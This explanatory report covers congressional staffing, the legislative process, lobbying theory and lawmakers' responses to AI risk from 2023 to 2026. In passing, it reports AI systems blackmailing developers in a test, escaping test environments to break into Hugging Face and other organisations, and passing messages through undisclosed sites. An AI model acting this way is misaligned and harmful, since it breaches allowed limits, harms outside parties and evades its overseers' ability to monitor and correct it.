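# How Legislators and Their Staff Engage with AI Safety Proposals, and How Technical Safety Groups Can Build Policy Expertise

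## How does a legislature get advice on a technical subject?

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers expect later models to reach superintelligence, meaning they would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that people could no longer direct, correct or shut down such a system, which they call loss of control. In 2023, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the chief executives of leading AI companies declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" (García Martínez, 2025, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*). Researchers and campaigners have since asked legislators to act on that concern.

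Few legislators can judge such a request unaided. A member of the US Congress can turn to the staff of their own office, to the staff of a committee or to the research agencies that work for Congress. Quite often, though, the advice comes from whoever asked for the meeting. How much weight each of these carries depends on how Congress staffs itself and on where in the process a bill is likely to fail. (The word "Congress" also names each two-year term of the House and Senate: the 118th ran from 2023 to the start of 2025, and the 119th is now sitting.)

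### Who works in a congressional office

Outsiders who come to talk about AI mostly meet staffers, the employees of a legislator or a committee. Members run their offices as they please, but the ranks are fairly standard. From most to least influential, they are the chief of staff, the legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents, and interns and fellows. This ranking comes from *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a published conversation between Orpheus and hath about the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staffers in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety. However, an intern whom the member trusts as the office's expert on a subject can have more influence than the title suggests.

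The best guide to what these people do is the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025), an analysis of 1,377 job advertisements from members' offices. The chief of staff is the member's most senior adviser and runs the office. The legislative director leads the policy team and tries to move the member's proposals through committee and onto the floor. Legislative assistants draft bills and amendments, write memos and floor statements, and meet advocacy groups. Legislative correspondents, generally in their first job on Capitol Hill, answer the mail and research the replies.

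AI usually falls to a legislative assistant, who also handles many other issues. The advertisements for that post list portfolios of one to nine issues and ask for up to two years of relevant Hill experience. Orpheus met mostly assistants and correspondents and only a few legislative directors. These staffers' instructions can be vague. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes staffers who come to him knowing only that "my boss wants to do something on AI".

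House offices also have few staff to spare for a new subject. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted names in the House telephone directory and found an average of about 15 staff per member, with 8.4 in Washington and 6.7 in the district. The law caps a House office at 18 permanent employees plus four part-time or temporary ones. Senators have more staff. Advertisements for a Senate legislative director mention managing 12 to 18 legislative staff, which is more than a typical House member's entire Washington staff.

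### Committee staff

Personal staff work for one member and also handle that member's constituents and public image. Committee staff serve a panel with a fixed subject, such as armed services or energy and commerce, and Congress generally treats them as its subject experts. House committees employed 1,891 people in 1977 and 1,170 in 2023, a fall of 38 per cent, while the total House workforce grew slightly. Most of the loss came between 1994 and 1995, when committee staff fell from 1,947 to 1,258, according to Petersen's figures. Leadership staff roughly tripled over the whole period, though from a very small base.

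Committees, which read bills most closely, have therefore lost expertise. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, which handles much technology legislation as well as health care and energy, had 88 staff in 2023. Jim Saksa reported in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, that conservative and liberal experts at a House hearing all called for more staff. Their agreement is some evidence that Congress needs more staff, since the two camps want quite different laws from it.

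### From a draft to the floor

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, though anyone can write one. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual process. Members and their staff take a proposal to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan attorneys turn it into statutory language. They may then circulate the draft to colleagues to find co-sponsors before filing it.

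In the House, the Speaker, advised by the parliamentarian, then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it and names one as primary. The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee whose subject predominates in it. A draft's wording can therefore determine which committees consider it. A bill about AI in weapons goes to different committees than a bill about AI in consumer products, even if both would require the same tests on the same model.

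The committee's chair then decides whether the committee acts on a bill. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, so the chair picks which ones get a hearing, where invited witnesses testify, or a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill can advance without a hearing but in practice needs a markup, and chairs rarely hold one unless they expect to win the vote. The chair can also set a referred bill aside and put forward a new draft on the same subject, so a group's ideas may advance under another member's name.

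Bills usually die at this stage, without anyone having to vote against them. LegiScan's tracking page, *US Congress Legislature*, lists 19,315 measures introduced in the 118th Congress and 275 completed, or about 1.4 per cent. For the 119th, it listed 16,767 introduced and 101 completed by June 2026. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores* (Volden and Wiseman, 2025) reports that the average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills, while the House produced less than one law for every two members.

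A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, but it isn't guaranteed a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the floor. Most of those bills go through under "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority to pass. For the others, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets the terms of debate for each bill, and a simple majority is enough to pass it.

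Getting a bill through the Senate is harder. A bill comes up if no senator objects or if the Senate votes to proceed to it, and in modern practice that vote generally needs the support of three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators. Opponents can then prolong debate on the bill itself, which again takes 60 votes to stop. Even one senator who signals an objection, called a hold, can keep the majority leader from trying to bring the bill up without a vote. Of the Senate bills that got beyond committee in the 115th Congress (2017 to 2019), 49 per cent died in the Senate, 20 per cent passed there but never became law, 24 per cent became laws in their own right, and 7 per cent became part of other laws (Center for Effective Lawmaking, 2024). For a bill to become law, both chambers must agree to identical text and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

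That last 7 per cent is easy to overlook if you count only members' own bills that a president signed. Congress can hardly avoid passing certain bills nearly every year, especially the annual defence authorisation, and members attach their own proposals to them. Representative Don Bacon introduced 59 bills in the 118th Congress. None became law under its own title, but Volden and Wiseman found the substance of 11 in other bills that did. The substance of ten bills by Joaquin Castro, a Democrat in a Republican-controlled House, became law the same way.

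A member's position still makes a large difference to their success in lawmaking. Volden and Wiseman score each member on fifteen measures of how many bills they sponsor, how far those bills get and how substantial they are. In the 118th Congress, House committee chairs averaged 2.47 and members of the minority party averaged 0.55, where the chamber average is set at 1. But chairs, too, now get fewer of their own bills enacted. They averaged about one each in that Congress, the lowest rate in records that begin in 1973. Volden and Wiseman attribute the decline to reforms in the mid-1990s that moved power from committees to party leaders. An AI proposal now needs support from party leaders as well as the committee of jurisdiction.

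### Congress's own experts

Congress also maintains agencies to inform it. The Congressional Research Service writes nonpartisan reports and answers members' questions, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. Congress used to have an agency for technical subjects like AI, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and defunded in 1995 during Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government. House committees lost a third of their staff the same year.

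The office began a study when the head of a committee asked for one and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved it. It sent the full report to the committee and a summary to every member. In 23 years the office produced some 750 reports, including a few in-depth analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Its final annual budget was $22 million, about $45 million in today's money.

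Part of the old office's work has passed to the Government Accountability Office, which set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019 that has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a like-for-like replacement. Current proposals would rebuild the old office in some form, enlarge the new team, pay for more committee staff, or create a congressional office to work on the details of regulation. Zach Graves, who argued with Kosar for a revival in 2018, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million a year and would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less. Congress can fund its own agencies at any level it likes, but both men, who advocate a revival, say few members want to argue for one because voters tend to think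 Congress is already overstaffed. In the meantime, privately funded fellowships place technologists in members' offices, and companies offer briefings.

Germany never closed its equivalent office. It was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, six months after ChatGPT launched.

### The UK Parliament

British legislators have even less help. García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between late 2024 and May 2025. She says a member of the House of Commons has three to five staffers, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. She judged 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she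 met to be only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of a chatbot. These are one campaigner's impressions, but a US House member has 15 staffers, so the comparison would hold even if her staff counts were somewhat off.

In a parliamentary system, civil servants in government departments develop more of the policy, and individual legislators do less of the drafting, than in the US. Congress writes the laws itself, so a shortage of knowledge in its offices affects the text of those laws more directly.

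### Lobbying as a subsidy

Short-handed offices accept help, and a well-known theory in political science starts from that fact. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, set out to explain something that had puzzled researchers since the 1960s: lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. (They use "lobbying" broadly, for direct contact by any organised group, including charities and think tanks that would call it education.)

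Two older theories don't explain well why lobbyists approach legislators who already agree with them. If lobbying is an exchange of campaign money for votes, it makes little sense to pay legislators who would have voted the same way without the money. The sums are also oddly small. One study found that farm groups added only $180 per legislator in contributions around the 1985 farm bill. If lobbying is persuasion, a lobbyist uses private information about voters or a policy's effects to change a legislator's mind, and should therefore focus on the undecided. A legislator deciding how to vote can also rely on colleagues, party whips and committee reports, and hardly needs the long analyses that interest groups keep producing.

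Hall and Deardorff assume instead that legislators know roughly what they want but lack the means to pursue it. Having influence beyond casting a vote takes work, and time and staff are scarce. Each member cares about several issues, some more than others, and lobbyists are specialists while legislators are generalists. In the model, a legislator divides a fixed budget of effort between progress on one issue (*Pa*) and progress on all others (*Po*), choosing the mix that gives the highest utility, *U*(*Pa*, *Po*). Persuasion would change *U*, which represents what the legislator wants. A subsidy from a lobbyist leaves *U* unchanged and enlarges the budget by providing policy analysis, information about where others stand, or labour such as drafting an amendment.

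The effect of a group's help depends on its form. Suppose an office gives a tenth of its time to AI, and a group saves it ten hours by writing a speech the member had already decided to give. On Hall and Deardorff's assumptions, the office divides the extra time as it divides the rest, so about one hour goes to AI and nine go elsewhere. An office that gives half its time to AI would put in five hours, which is the reason for helping the keenest allies most. Usually, though, the help works more like a matching grant, because the office has to contribute something to use it. For example, a group brings an idea for an amendment, the member likes it, and an assistant drops other work to develop it with the group. Progress on AI now takes less effort relative to progress on other issues, so the office pursues more of it.

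The theories send a group with few staff of its own to different doors:

| Legislator | If lobbying is persuasion | If lobbying is subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Committed ally | Little reason to visit | First choice |
| Weak ally | Visit, to counter the other side | Some help, less than a committed ally gets |
| Undecided | First choice | Seldom, since the help may go to waste |
| Firm opponent | Little reason to visit | Never |
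| Committee chair or party leader | Often a poor prospect, with settled views | An excellent one if already an ally, because the office gets more done |

Hall and Deardorff expect persuasion when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely, and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly uncommon because so much of the work on a bill happens in committee or in private negotiation. They also allow that a public campaign can change what legislators want. When constituents start to care about an issue, its supporters in the legislature work harder and its opponents may go quiet.

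The theory is awkward to apply to AI risk because it takes the supply of allies as given. An ally here is someone who will spend effort on the issue, not just someone who sympathises. Hall and Deardorff give the example of a first-term member who is a committed environmentalist but sits on no relevant committee, and who may count for almost nothing as an ally. In 2023 Orpheus met many staffers like this, who seemed sincerely worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it. Only about a tenth of the offices spoke of introducing legislation or taking a central part in someone else's. Many staffers did ask whether he had draft bill text, which is a request for labour and fits the subsidy account well. But with so few committed offices and no vote in prospect, neither theory gave a strong reason to brief the uncommitted majority, unless a briefing can itself turn sympathy into effort.

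Hall and Deardorff's theory explains why groups without votes or money to offer can get access to legislators, because overworked offices value a reputation for accurate research. But it also implies that small organisations are at a disadvantage, since larger budgets buy more research and staff. Transformer reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in a single year, compared with $16.5 million for Google and $26 million for Meta. According to the theory, this money can have an effect without changing any legislator's view, by helping members who already agree with the companies get more done.

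## What have lawmakers said about AI risk since 2023?

Members of Congress have discussed the risk of losing control of AI since 2023, mostly in settings that could not produce a bill, such as closed forums, roundtables and a committee without legislative authority. They were first responding to experts' predictions, but by the summer of 2026 they were responding to break-ins that AI systems had carried out. Many more members joined the discussion that September, after a researcher resigned from a leading AI company with a warning about extinction.

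### Forums and a road map, 2023 to 2024

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired it, read out Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. That July, the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both warned about losing control of AI.

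Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, preferred private discussion. He formed a working group with one fellow Democrat and two Republicans, and they invited executives, researchers and critics to a series of closed AI Insight Forums. The forum of 6 December 2023 had the title "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.)

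Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was one guest who did not accept the premise. She told the senators that most doomsday predictions depended on a hypothetical "God-like AI", a phrase from the investor Ian Hogarth. She compared them with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists had written papers that took the idea seriously and the press had amplified it, but nothing happened. She thought halting the collider research over such a remote possibility would have been a mistake, and that apocalyptic language made it harder to discuss particular risks in good faith.

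The analogy is weaker than it looks because physicists could check their fears about the collider against cosmic rays, which had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Nobody has a comparable check for superintelligence, and Omaar described research on AI safety as nascent. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, rather than concluding that senators should ignore the risk, because experts disagree and policymakers can't know which of them are right. Its staff would agree on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), devise tests for it, and plan whom to notify if anyone built it.

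The working group's 2024 report recommended that the US spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. The Republicans who took control of both chambers in 2025 concentrated on innovation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. By then, President Trump had rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI oversight. In November 2026, John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said of his party's record, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

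### A hearing about China, June 2025

Members of both parties next took up loss of control in June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on why the US must lead in AI. Most of the talk was about beating China, but Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told members that there were two races. One was with China, for economic and military advantage. The other was towards superintelligence, and any country that got there might lose control of what it had built.

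Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports some of the questions that followed. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to face, but she left no time for an answer. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that carry out AI research themselves, which could make progress too fast for people to supervise. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, cited an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail its developers. When Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, tried to reassure him that safety testing could help, Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Dusty Johnson, a Republican from South Dakota, suspected that the day's testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

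The members were responding to witnesses and to experiments that AI companies had published about their own models, not to an accident. Transformer found the mood more grounded and more durable than a similar burst of concern in spring 2023, but allowed that this might be wishful thinking. One reason for doubt was that the Senate was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI that same week. Another was that this select committee can investigate and hold hearings but can't mark up a bill, so other committees would have to take up the AGI safety bill that Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, said he was working on.

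### The Oversight roundtable, April 2026

Ten months later, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". This time many members openly worried about a particular product, Anthropic's Mythos model, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic had announced the model and restricted it to selected customers because it could apparently get past the defences of banks and government agencies. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

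Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked in 2023, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he also asked the government to fund AI safety research seriously, because people need to know much more about how the models work. Omaar had told the Senate much the same, so even the sceptics whom Congress invited wanted it to prepare in case they were wrong.

But members meant very different things by the dangers of AI. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral, nearly the opposite of the fear that AI will kill people. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican,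 wanted to know how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Counting everyone in the room who sounded anxious would greatly overstate how many were thinking about loss of control.

Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said of Congress, "I don't have faith in this institution." He predicted that it would fail to set sensible limits and would find ten years later that "the house is on fire."

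### Break-ins and a resignation, summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its own models had broken into other organisations' systems.

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats and no Republicans signed a letter to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). The signatories asked him to arrange open hearings immediately, at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. They wanted to know what had caused the incidents, whether the companies had been negligent, and what regulation would prevent a repeat. They wrote that the incidents might be "the canary in the coal mine", and also cited predictions of mass unemployment.

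Congress was in recess until 14 September. Six days before it returned, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity this decade. He had worked in the industry for three years, first at OpenAI, and gave up his Anthropic equity to speak out. Several employees who stayed at Anthropic said publicly that they shared the fear. Four days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, said within hours that they agreed.

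Members of Congress reacted within a day or two. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens who called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff" on a daytime talk show. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Sam Silverman, an adviser on technology and politics, attributed the reaction to most politicians never having heard from a researcher before. Several researchers had testified since 2023, but only a few members sit on any one panel, and a viral post could reach the rest.

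Others were unconvinced. "I think he's wrong," the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, adding that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member still agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better.

Democratic leaders were more careful than the party's rank and file. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" and promised to make AI a priority, but did not commit to a bill. Schumer, now minority leader, asked for a classified briefing for all senators, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He wanted it to cover how frontier models are tested, how far China can obtain advanced chips, and how attackers might use AI against American infrastructure.

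Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has become one of the field's most prominent critics; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has long argued for more caution; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face and could explain what one company's models had done. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Schumer, by contrast, had given technology executives a prominent place at his 2023 forums.

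### What the incidents prompted, and what the warnings did

Reporters mostly credit Coxon with prompting the alarm in September, but members of Congress who explained their concern in writing tended to cite the break-ins. On 16 September Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and nine colleagues, three of them Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties, urging them to advance legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. The passages Common Dreams quotes from the letter are about the attack on Hugging Face, which the members treated as a turning point. Beyer added "growing warnings from leaders and researchers" as a reason only in a separate post.

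The sequence over those six weeks was as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Stated reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August | House Democrats request hearings | The incidents; job losses | Casar and colleagues |
| Week before the resignation | Ted Lieu and Bill Foster, both Democrats, discuss a House select committee on AI with Jeffries | Unknown | Hindustan Times |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | | The Straits Times |
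| 9 September | Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, tells OpenAI that his Senate subcommittee is investigating it; Blumenthal also demands information | The attack on Hugging Face | Hindustan Times |
| 9 September | Luna proposes a special session | The country's future with AI | Solender |
| 14 September | Schumer requests a classified briefing | "Warning bells", with no single event named | The Straits Times |
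| 16 September | Beyer and colleagues ask for legislation | The attack on Hugging Face | Common Dreams |
| 16 September | Date of Sanders's briefing | The incident, and "extraordinary dangers" to humanity | Stan |

The request for hearings and the talks about a select committee came before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused either. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the day after he quit. His resignation may have influenced their timing, but they asked about an event that had been public for weeks.

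The resignation seems to have changed how many members spoke up, and from which party. Only Democrats signed the August request for hearings, but Republicans spoke up within days of Coxon's post. Other factors may also explain the change. Members had less occasion to act during the recess. In the week Coxon quit, six research groups said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more undisclosed sites to pass messages. Amodei's appeal followed almost immediately, and an election was eight weeks away.

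AI company chiefs had signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, but it didn't prompt a similar response, which suggests that warnings have more effect once something has gone wrong. Most likely, the break-ins gave lawmakers something specific to investigate, and the resignation then led many more of them to speak in the same week.

### The case for restraint

House Republican leaders gave no sign in September that they considered AI safety urgent. The House had four working days left before the election, and Johnson planned to use part of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Defending the delay on CNN on 13 September, he said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. He said lawmakers shouldn't panic and should treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies, without stifling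 American innovation.

He also argued that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology, so any regulation had to be a partnership with the companies. He suggested that members meet with the leading AI executives and said he had raised the idea with Trump. The next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump sees AI as a contest that the US must not lose and as something that drives the stock market.

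Johnson had a point about expertise, given how thinly staffed House offices are. But by the time he spoke, some of the executives he wanted Congress to defer to were themselves calling for a slower pace. Their companies also disagreed with one another. OpenAI and others publicly welcomed oversight but at times privately warned against steps they considered too burdensome, while Anthropic often wanted stricter rules than the rest. A legislator who defers to industry therefore still has to choose whom in the industry to believe. Spencer Overton, a law professor, had raised a democratic objection at the April roundtable, telling members that constituents look to the people they elected, not to companies, for protection.

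The argument about China depends on whether a country could build superintelligence and keep control of it, which neither side can prove. If it could, coming second could be very harmful, and a delay at home would help a rival. If whoever builds it is likely to lose control, winning gains nothing and it makes more sense to seek limits that bind both countries. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, took this second approach in September, when he called for urgent talks with China on guardrails and testing. Moran, who had asked about automated research in 2025, took a position somewhere between the two. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate, prudent policymaking to reduce the risks.

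Some of Trump's allies questioned the motives of people who warned about AI risk. Cruz and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that support liberal causes and have some ties to Anthropic staff. Taylor Budowich, who runs an advocacy group that backs Trump's AI agenda, described the calls for regulation as "naked political activism". Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The accusation could make it politically risky for a Republican to repeat his warning, even though his motives don't determine whether he was right about the risk. Cruz backed work on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic risks the same week he shared the posts.

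Trump did agree to one measure, a voluntary accord that he and the heads of six large technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

### The midterms and the select committee

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, they will gain control of the agenda and the power to subpoena witnesses (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, called for her party to begin with a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, endorsed her post. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, had a different priority for the new Congress, which was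 to give cyber defenders AI tools that could find vulnerabilities before attackers did. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports both positions and quotes Trump as saying he is "100% in favor" of superintelligence.

Much of the argument that followed was about committees. AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is spread across committees that rarely work together. A select committee is a panel that a chamber sets up for a particular subject, usually for a limited time. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee for the Senate after Coxon's resignation, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call on 29 September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

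Hickenlooper withheld his endorsement from Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the new Senate majority, while he asked both for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". In his letter of 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) suggested a select committee with enough power and resources to help the Senate keep up with AI. He also wanted senators to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction. His reasons were partly electoral. He wrote that Democrats had a "two-year audition" before the next presidential election and that the committee would help make them the party Americans trust on AI.

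Van Hollen answered with a plan to move bipartisan bills through the Senate, set up a bipartisan joint committee and have the existing committees oversee the industry more closely (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, went further in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which focuses on the danger of automated AI research.

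Senators who run committees were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, told reporters he would want to see the specifics. Cruz said a plan to take AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk. Even Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and expected to chair the committee on health, education and labour, didn't immediately support the idea. Some House members had privately objected in September because a new panel might clash with existing ones over jurisdiction, although most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support in the House. The anonymous Democrat who considered Coxon wrong favoured a select committee to study AI because other offices then wouldn't have to "waste" their own staff's time learning the subject.

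That is an advantage when expertise is scarce, but earlier working groups and committees on AI never got bills beyond basic proposals and road maps. Whether a new committee would do better depends largely on whether it could send bills to the floor, which Hickenlooper left open. Without that power, it could investigate and publicise, as the China committee did in 2025, but would then have to persuade the committee chairs whose subject it had taken over.

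Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December by 38 votes to 12, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. The contest was mostly about his decade as leader and his record on government funding and Israel, so the result was not a verdict on the joint committee. Unlike his opponent, Schumer had not publicly committed to creating one. His spokeswoman had said he was preparing an "ambitious AI agenda" with the incoming heads of the existing committees.

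Jeffries, whom House Democrats nominated as the next Speaker, had not decided on a select committee when Solender wrote in September. It emerged in November that one of his staffers had built an AI program to track Democrats' posts, and that after Coxon's resignation the program had produced a memo recommending hearings and oversight "rather than a bill". His office said he didn't know about the program and never used its material, according to *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), so the memo is weak evidence of his own intentions. Also in November, three House Democrats launched an AI Safety and Innovation caucus, an informal group without a committee's powers.

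A scandal about AI chips then took up much of lawmakers' attention. Most of the recent entries in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker of planned investigations concern Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, and how its products may have reached China despite US export controls. Several senior Republicans joined the Democrats in demanding answers. They had been slow to address the risk of losing control of AI, but the Nvidia scandal involved China, which their leaders had treated as the main worry.

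Sanders tried to bring the Senate back to the larger danger with a floor speech at the start of December. He called AI a national emergency and said it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people can't control. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that in January he will reintroduce his bill to ban superintelligence. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that, on 4 December, lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should displace state ones or whether the Senate needs a new committee. Trump can veto any bill they pass, but he can't veto hearings or subpoenas, which Democrats could begin to use as soon as the new Congress meets.

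## How widespread is the concern, and is it partisan?

A legislator may have heard that people could lose control of AI without believing it. One who believes it may still care more about the cost of living, and one who cares a great deal may still vote against every bill on the subject. Counts of worried lawmakers tend not to separate these cases. Most rely on public statements, which show that a member has heard of a risk but are weaker evidence that the member believes in it, and reveal little about how the member would rank it against other problems or vote.

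### Every member's public statements

Roe (2026) tried to cover all of Congress for about $300 in *What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January. Roe had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then used the statements to score each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to all of humanity, and how far competition with China drove their views. Roe plotted the scores against ideology ratings from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

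Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and Roe left them off the plots. Few of the others seemed to take AGI seriously, and those who did came from across the ideological range. Roe estimated that there were roughly 20 and listed 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders.

The list is evenly split between the parties, but their reasons for thinking AGI matters differ. Sanders and all but one of the ten Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, had voiced at least some concern about safety. Only four of the ten Republicans had: Josh Hawley, Nathaniel Moran, Mike Rounds and Dan Crenshaw, whom Roe counted as a "maybe". The other six talked mainly or only about losing a race with China. Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if the US fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". In Congress as a whole, most of the members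 with the highest scores for worry about humanity were also Democrats, although Roe thought that plot looked mostly like noise.

One reader of the post pointed out that language models are bad at placing things on a numerical scale. Roe agreed that the scores were noisy but thought they contained much more signal than noise. Roe made them more stable by averaging GPT-4o's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. But if GPT-4o assigns equal probability to 90 and 30, the member gets a 60, which neither reading supports. Roe also checked many of the quotations and found few errors.

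Another reader, who had recently started working in policy, warned that what members say differs from what they believe. A member can claim to be concerned about an issue and then oppose every bill that addresses it, because every bill has flaws that can serve as an excuse.

The list also depends on what a search finds. It omits Neal Dunn, who sounded worried at the June 2025 hearing on China. It includes Jill Tokuda, who spoke at the same hearing, though Roe notes that her public statements are very limited. Some of the 151 members without quotes may worry in private.

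Roe noticed that three of the members of Congress most concerned about AI safety have some technical background. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's degree in machine learning. Roe concluded that those who know the technology fear it. Three people are weak evidence for that, especially since all three are Democrats. Beyer took up the subject while in office, so his interest in AI may have led to his training.

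### Attitudes to AI and its regulation

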